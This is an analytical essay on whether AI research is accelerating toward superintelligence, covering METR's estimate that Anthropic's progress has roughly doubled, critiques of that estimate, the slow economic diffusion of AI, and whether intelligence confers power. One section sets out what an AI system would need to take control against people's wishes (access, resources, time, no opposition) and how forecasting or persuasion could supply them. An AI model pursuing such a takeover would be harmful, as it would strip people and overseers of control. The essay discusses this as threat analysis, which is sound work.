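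Bottlenecks are a strong argument against an unlimited intelligence explosion, but a weaker one against superintelligence by 2036. Even if they limited research to five times its ordinary speed, ten years of research would take only two. A critic who relies on bottlenecks has to show that they keep research close to its ordinary speed, or that superintelligence is many decades of ordinary research away.

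### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best public evidence about how much AI research has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

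The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. Other choices of data and method give different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
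|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| An earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | 1.7 times |

METR's figure is lower when it includes other developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's acceleration could be real. The last row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in the spring and no lasting change in pace, but the internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

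METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on Good's fourth premise, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

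Few people had expected so large a change so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The doubling came within about a year of those forecasts being made, though it was at one company and was smaller than a tripling.

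Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the doubling implies researchers' work has sped up by much more. If better algorithms and more computing power each used to contribute half of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

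Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra calculates that if the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments has not sped up, labour must speed up four to nine times for algorithms to improve two to three times faster. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour speedup needed to roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure of ten. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR itself had earlier found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was little help in judging the real level of risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Cotra's figure also assumes that labour and experiments are equally important, which is close to what Whitfill and Wu could not establish.

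The staff figure would still matter if it were even roughly right. A rise from four times to twelve would pass Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold unless the models had gained about eight points on the index in the meantime. But that comparison uses two surveys and treats staff speed as the whole of research effort, so it can only suggest that the September calculation is out of date.

A doubling in the rate of progress does not by itself show that λ + φ exceeds 1. A powerful new tool speeds up research even when the feedback is weak, but the pace falls back as the easy ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If the feedback were self-sustaining, progress would keep accelerating even without more staff or chips. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is too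 short a period to distinguish compounding acceleration from a growth spurt.

### Salvaggio's objections

Salvaggio calls the assessment "a report commissioned by Anthropic" and says the organisation that produced it has close ties to the industry it monitors. He notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, and that the report appeared shortly before the company sold shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Evidence that a company's research is speeding up could attract investors.

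METR says that it took no payment from Anthropic for the work, according to Bot Mutiny, although the word "commissioned" suggests otherwise. Anthropic did supply free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR (2026) has also criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, finding in a May 2026 review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The November findings also went further than Anthropic's public position. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when AI plausibly doubles its rate of progress. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators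 in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

These facts make it unlikely that the findings were fabricated to favor Anthropic. But METR was not fully independent, because it relied on Anthropic for access and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Anthropic's incentives are also hard to judge, because a finding of rapid acceleration is awkward for a company's safety team but attractive to its investors.

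The redactions are a more serious problem. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. That is believable, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a competitor. But METR's assurance that the hidden evidence mattered is no substitute for seeing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone other than METR examine the full report.

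Salvaggio also objects to what METR measured. The benchmarks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and recent training methods improve performance on that kind of task. This progress does not necessarily bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not rebut this objection.

Cunningham and colleagues build the same possibility into their model by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that the wider economy uses. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time, with impressive results in mathematics and programming, while AI improved much more slowly at everything else. This would be an unusual intelligence explosion, and it would fit Kapoor and colleagues' "growing chasm" well. The gap might not last, though,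 because a system good only at improving algorithms could discover a better way for models to learn, and broad abilities might then catch up.

Salvaggio's most ambitious objection is that a closed loop degrades. He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that many copies of one model will converge on the same ideas unless something brings in variety. This is a real danger for a system that learns only from its own output, but AI companies do not currently run such a system. Their agents carry out experiments that can produce unexpected results, and human researchers still choose many of the directions. The objection becomes more important as companies remove people from the process, because someone or something must then detect when the agents are all making the same mistake.

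### Newport's missing innovations

In the September 2026 essay, Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. If they are, Newport argues, "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing, and larger language models would not be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport calls this a recycled idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

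The complaint about details was fair for much of the idea's history. It is less fair now that Cunningham and colleagues have given a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, estimated most of its terms and listed the data that companies should publish. The idea's age isn't much of an objection either, because Good's first premise was plainly false in 1965 and for decades afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one of the texts Newport is answering, describes how the company's staff went from pasting short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Those agents are still some distance from a model that builds its successor, but the premise is now true to some degree.

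Newport may well be right that important inventions are missing. Cunningham and colleagues name some candidates themselves, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings and something like a good researcher's taste. Patel also thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities.

But the date of superintelligence depends on how quickly the missing innovations are found, as well as on how many there are. Suppose superintelligence needs ten more inventions, and each would have taken two years at the old pace. The work would then take 20 years, well beyond 2036. If AI made the search five times faster, it would take four years. To defend a late date, Newport therefore needs to show that AI will not speed up the search for new principles the way it has sped up well-specified work.

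The results of 2026 help only partly with that question. Williams lists a computer-checked solution to one Millennium Prize problem and, in November, the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. But people had already stated those problems exactly, which no one has done for a missing principle of learning. Inventing a new training method is closer to what Newport has in mind, and when Epoch AI tested agents on that, they fell far short of the human researchers.

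Research on systems that improve themselves is also at an early stage. Wu, Xu and colleagues survey it in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Existing studies do not yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates, and the quality of feedback is one of the main constraints. This supports Newport's description of what AI systems can do today. It gives much less support to the flat claim that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build superintelligence, because that claim also covers systems they have not yet built.

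## Why effects may lag behind capability

If AI companies automate much of their research, hospitals, farms and tax offices will still have to put the resulting systems to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, even if the systems improve very quickly.

### Four stages and their speed limits

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they divide the path from a research idea to a changed economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or company to use a product. Diffusion, in the narrow sense used here, is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits that lets a whole economy benefit. Narayanan's slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

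| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A capable model may still be unreliable, and the last details take longest |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
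| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Innovation takes time because a model is only one part of a product. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media feeds, where the model that picks the posts depends on perhaps a million lines of other code. That example is now dated because, as oliviahelens points out, coding agents write much of this surrounding software, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But a product also has to work reliably when customers do unexpected things, and faster coding solves only part of that problem.

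Slow adoption can also hold back innovation, because developers improve a product by seeing how it fails in use. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to expand road testing gradually to avoid endangering people.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the need for so much data is a weakness of current AI that future systems may not share. This is a good answer about learning but a weaker one about testing. A teenager can get a licence after one short test because examiners know how human drivers usually go wrong, but nobody knows how a new kind of driver usually goes wrong.

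### The electrification of factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical analogy is the arrival of electric motors in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the earlier system, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

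Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors then spread slowly:

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some coal, but energy was usually only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually every machine its own motor.

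Only this last arrangement, called unit drive, let factories do without the shafts altogether. Owners could now place machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports of output rising by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

So manufacturers knew about the large gains almost two decades before most factory power was electric. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner gains by scrapping a working factory only if, for each unit of output:

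running cost of the old factory > running cost of the new factory + cost of building the new factory

Suppose an old factory makes a product for $90, while a new one could make it for $70, plus $30 per product to cover construction. The new factory is the better design, and someone starting from nothing would build it, but the owner of the old factory saves $10 on every product by keeping it until it wears out.

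Electricity was also expensive until prices fell substantially between 1914 and 1917. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, companies built many fully electric factories. Manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright partly attribute this faster growth to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which raised wages and led employers to hire and organise workers differently.

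This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a technology can be available long before it has large economic effects. It is weaker evidence that AI's effects will take four decades to arrive, because much of the period after 1883 went into making electricity good and cheap enough. Before 1885, most direct-current motors had less than one horsepower. The productivity boom came within about five years of the fall in prices. The effects of electrification also surged in the 1920s after being gradual for 30 years, so a forecast that they would stay gradual would have been badly wrong.

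### When mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can ruin or end lives. They compiled about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic made a more complex tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

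The AI Futures Project thinks these examples come from the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine the pace. In its 2025 reply to the essay, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures often include harmless uses like transcribing dictated notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

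The two surveys are hard to reconcile, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment. But they suggest that individual professionals can start using AI long before their institutions decide what to do about it. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot is still responsible for the decision, but letting software make that decision requires much stronger evidence.

For rare harms, that evidence takes a long time to collect. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles of driving. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving n hundred million miles without a death would be:

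chance of no deaths = e^(−n)

A self-driving fleet would need to drive around 300 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it was safer than human drivers. At the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles, that distance would produce three deaths on average, and the chance of none would be about 5%. A major change to the software makes the earlier miles less informative. Less serious crashes are more common, so developers can measure their rate sooner.

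### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has driven far enough to compare its rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports this result and also that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

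Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as an example of people protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. If Waymo's 82% figure held on freeways, moving passengers back to human drivers would probably cause more injuries. But the figure is an average, so the cars could still behave dangerously in rare situations, such as by ignoring a closure that protects road workers.

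The cars also made a mistake that few human drivers would make, so this delay came partly from a lack of capability. Better software might remove the reason for the ban, which makes it weaker evidence for the normal technology view. The ban was also narrow, and a week later Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Driverless cars took about 20 years to get this far, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. Growth from here could be faster, because a company can copy a reliable driving system into every new car, whereas every human driver has to learn separately. It would still need to buy the cars and get permission to run them in each place.

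### Breast screening

AI for breast screening has stronger evidence behind it than most medical AI, because researchers tested it in a large randomised trial in Sweden. The software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan.

Gommers and colleagues (2026) give the full results of a trial of about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

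The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Interim results came out in August 2023, but the full results did not appear until January 2026. To count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, the researchers had to follow the women for about two years after their scans. A faster computer would not have shortened that wait. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

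The trial tested software that was about five years old by January 2026, and newer versions may well be better. A national screening programme that wants to act on the results still has to buy a system, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible when the system misses a cancer. A programme that insisted on full trial results could not have started any of this before 2026.

Some clinics began using AI routinely within months of the Swedish trial's start. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers 12 German screening sites where radiologists could choose to use AI in their ordinary work from July 2021. This supports the AI Futures Project's point about bold adopters, although radiologists at those sites still made the final decisions.

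AI has been useful in medicine and driving for years, but its use has remained restricted. Better AI could remove some causes of delay, such as errors on freeways, but it has much less influence over how long a cancer takes to appear.

### Users, working hours and jobs

The number of people who use AI has grown quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

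Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these figures measure access and are weak evidence of how much people use AI, or what for. For example, before GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used the "thinking" models on any given day. Use of those models then rose dramatically, so a single product improvement removed a barrier that might have looked like a deep-rooted habit.

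Working hours are a better measure of depth. In a survey from August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The accompanying estimate of the gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%. The two ranges fit a simple formula:

gain in productivity = share of hours using AI × gain in each of those hours

If using AI for 3.5% of work hours raises overall productivity by 0.875%, the gain in each of those hours is 25%. With the same gain per hour, using AI for 40% of work hours would raise productivity by 10%. That would be a large but one-time gain. Further growth would require AI to help more in each hour or to be used in more hours.

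These numbers are a baseline from before the current generation of agents, not a description of late 2026. The blogger oliviahelens also objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies' automated use of AI and probably misses the heaviest individual users. The problem grows as agents improve, because an agent working overnight may do a great deal without adding to anyone's hours of AI use.

The AI Futures Project makes the related objection that time spent is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get the formula for a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. This is a good reason not to rely on hours alone, but it doesn't show that AI is already transforming the economy. The ordinary growth figures Thompson found in May 2026 suggest that it wasn't at that point.

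Evidence from hiring is more worrying. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

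AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline, which began only months after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots could do far less than they can now. The pre-pandemic trend may also have been a poor guide to the years after the pandemic. Still, if AI does reduce employment, the effect could well show up first in hiring, because a company can leave a vacancy unfilled without reorganising or announcing redundancies. That can happen before the deeper changes that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

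### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Electricity needed power stations, wires and motors, but AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. In the same August 2024 survey, generative AI had reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that their buyers may have used them much more than people use generative AI. oliviahelens thinks social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than computers, because they became widespread within years.

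Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has changed how people experience adopting a technology. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s often waited years for prices to fall, and meanwhile learned to use it at work or at a friend's house. Now everyone has to decide at once whether to use each new AI feature. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because people still need to change how they work and organisations still need to change their rules. That seems right for a hospital but is less convincing for a freelance programmer, who has few rules to change.

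AI might also do some of the work of adoption. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests that sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to an existing job, whereas earlier technologies forced companies to redesign the job. An agent could learn a company's old software, connect it to new systems and train the staff. The AI Futures Project compares this to a lawyer consulting a paralegal, which requires no new machinery.

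If this works, it would remove much of the delay seen in electrification. But in 2025, OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a new agent can't learn it just by reading. And some obstacles are disagreements about who should decide or pay. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. An AI system could write a better modernisation plan but might still lack the authority to carry it out.

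Competition could force companies to adopt AI sooner. Newman raises the possibility that new companies, or countries with little regulation, will adopt AI aggressively and beat slower rivals, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. As the factory example shows, newcomers have an advantage because they have no old plant to protect, but established companies can survive for years with worse technology that they have already paid for. Competition should work fastest in industries that are cheap to enter and lightly regulated, such as software, and much more slowly in hospitals or aviation, where a newcomer needs permission to compete.

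The AI Futures Project's most important reply is that wide adoption may not matter much. Its forecast depends mainly on early use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it works, its staff are unusually good at using it, and few regulations restrict its use. The project expects the resulting superintelligence to overcome other obstacles later, for example by helping officials reduce bureaucracy.

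Most of the evidence about factories and hospitals does not apply to this reply. The dispute is then about whether a company can build such a system without first learning from years of use in the wider world, which makes the limits on AI research itself important. In November 2025 the two camps set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They used "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything more cheaply and quickly. Both sides agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually before strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

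Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because it will need feedback from the real world, and collecting that feedback takes time. "AI 2027" forecasts that automated research will produce strong AGI quickly. Both sides expected slow adoption in 2026, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

Both sides also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have already contradicted that prediction, at least for mathematics. Their shared expectation of gradual diffusion has held up much better so far, which is some evidence that capability can advance at a very different speed from its economic effects.

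### Slow diffusion and catastrophe

A slow spread of AI through the economy would give workers and governments time to adapt. Whether it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

Some dangers of AI grow as it is used more widely. If power grids, banks and armies all depended on similar AI systems, a shared fault could do enormous damage, and a system that escaped control would have access to more equipment. Slow and careful adoption reduces these dangers. In the *Common Ground* statement, both camps agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

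Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, and it may make misuse more dangerous. Attackers can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may take years to replace its old software. Wider use of AI by defenders could therefore improve safety, and both camps supported using it to strengthen defences against cyber-attacks and other threats.

Loss of control could also begin before a product reaches the public, because AI companies already use agents in their own research. Customers and most regulators can't see this internal use, and slow change in other industries would not limit it.

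Narayanan and Kapoor accept at least part of this concern. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce an intelligence explosion, but they joined the "AI 2027" forecasters in warning that rapid, secret improvements in AI capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Both groups want AI companies to disclose more about their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and how they control AI. They also want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion.

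## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the main reason people fear an intelligence explosion, which is the expectation that a far more intelligent system would also be far more powerful. They also doubt that "far more intelligent" has a clear meaning.

### The incoherence objection

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can have one without the others. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else. The usual conception instead puts all minds on one scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and room above them for machines. The writer Kevin Kelly made the same objection on the blog The Technium, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

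Narayanan and Kapoor add that human intelligence has no fixed place on any scale, because people use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help, since better AI also makes those people more capable.

"AI as Normal Technology" focuses on power rather than intelligence, and defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Human brains have changed little since before farming, but human power has grown enormously through tools, writing and institutions. Power can also come from rank, which lets a general command an army even if some of the privates are cleverer.

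The same history can also support the view that greater intelligence brings greater power. Chimpanzees had access to many of the same raw materials but never built armies. Tools and institutions explain most of the difference in power between modern and prehistoric people, but intelligence explains why only humans developed them.

### Cegłowski's cats and emus

An early and entertaining version of the objection is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. He reconstructed the argument for an AI catastrophe, as Bostrom had made it, from six premises:

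1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, which electronics could in principle imitate.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at electronic speed and could redesign itself without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

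The six premises are supposed to lead to a runaway increase in intelligence that ends in disaster, but none of them is about power. Cegłowski's best-known counterexamples, which Global Nerdy quotes, target that omission. Stephen Hawking could understand his cat's behaviour very well and still be unable to get it into a carrier if it didn't want to go. Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, would do no better. In the 1930s Australia sent motorised soldiers against the emus that were troubling its farmers, but the birds scattered and most survived.

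These examples show that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success in a particular contest. They are less convincing about the long run. A man may lose to a cat, but people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. The soldiers chose a poor method, and people have others, such as fences.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of danger from advanced AI, argued in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that some abilities are very general. The abilities that make people better than mice at building submarines evolved to solve quite different problems, and they also look useful for planning and invention, which help to win conflicts. MIRI added that machine minds would be much easier to redesign and multiply than brains.

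This is a good reason to expect intelligence to bring power eventually. It is weak evidence of how quickly that would happen, since people needed thousands of years and a great many workers to get from the first tools to the submarine.

### What a takeover would need

To take control against people's wishes, an AI system would need at least four things besides intelligence:

- **Access** to computers, accounts or people beyond the place where it runs.
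- **Resources**, such as money, computing power and, at some point, machines or people to act for it.
- **Time** to carry out a plan before anyone notices and shuts it down.
- **No effective opposition** from governments, companies and the other AI systems that people use for defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on outside limits like these in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. For example, a bank does not release money to a customer just because the customer is intelligent.

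But intelligence can help a system obtain all four. A system that can persuade an employee may gain access, and one that can predict markets can make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a company founder's claim that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is only an anecdote, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, but it shows how a system could use a purely mental skill to gain resources.

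Forecasting and persuasion are therefore good tests of the claim that intelligence brings power, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose both. In Part II of the essay, they predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. By persuasion, they mean "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that trained people may already be close to the best possible performance at some tasks, such as forecasting elections. Chance has a large influence on elections, and no amount of intelligence can predict it.

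### Forecasting world events

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

When the essay came out in April 2025, the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but significantly worse scores than the superforecasters.

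That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. It scored 0.108 against their 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus and others. But the questions had already been settled, so a web search might have revealed some of the answers. A live test covered only 64 questions and compared the system with prediction markets, not superforecasters.

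The claim of parity became stronger in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare those predictions with AI forecasts on later questions.

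Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result. The objection still matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is particularly about teams.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had beaten the market price by a statistically convincing margin. The superforecasters hadn't either. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of equal judgement, because a forecaster could do about as well by repeating the price.

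Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals | Statistically significant? |
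|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The prediction has held so far, because the bots have caught up with trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. But the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year, which is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

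If people are near the limit, the bots should now level off at about human level. The scores for spring and summer 2026 are too close to show whether they are. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that some limit exists but sees no reason to assume it is close to today's best performance. Six-day weather forecasts, for example, have improved greatly since 1990, even though nobody can predict the weather six months ahead.

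These contests also leave out the forecasts most useful to someone seeking power. A plan depends on the answers to conditional questions, such as how a rival will respond if a government raises tariffs. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts still think it trails the best superforecasters at them. Even on ordinary questions, the best human and AI forecasters can be wrong in the same way. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

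### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

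The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. The top performers among the experts could win up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After losing, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

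| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

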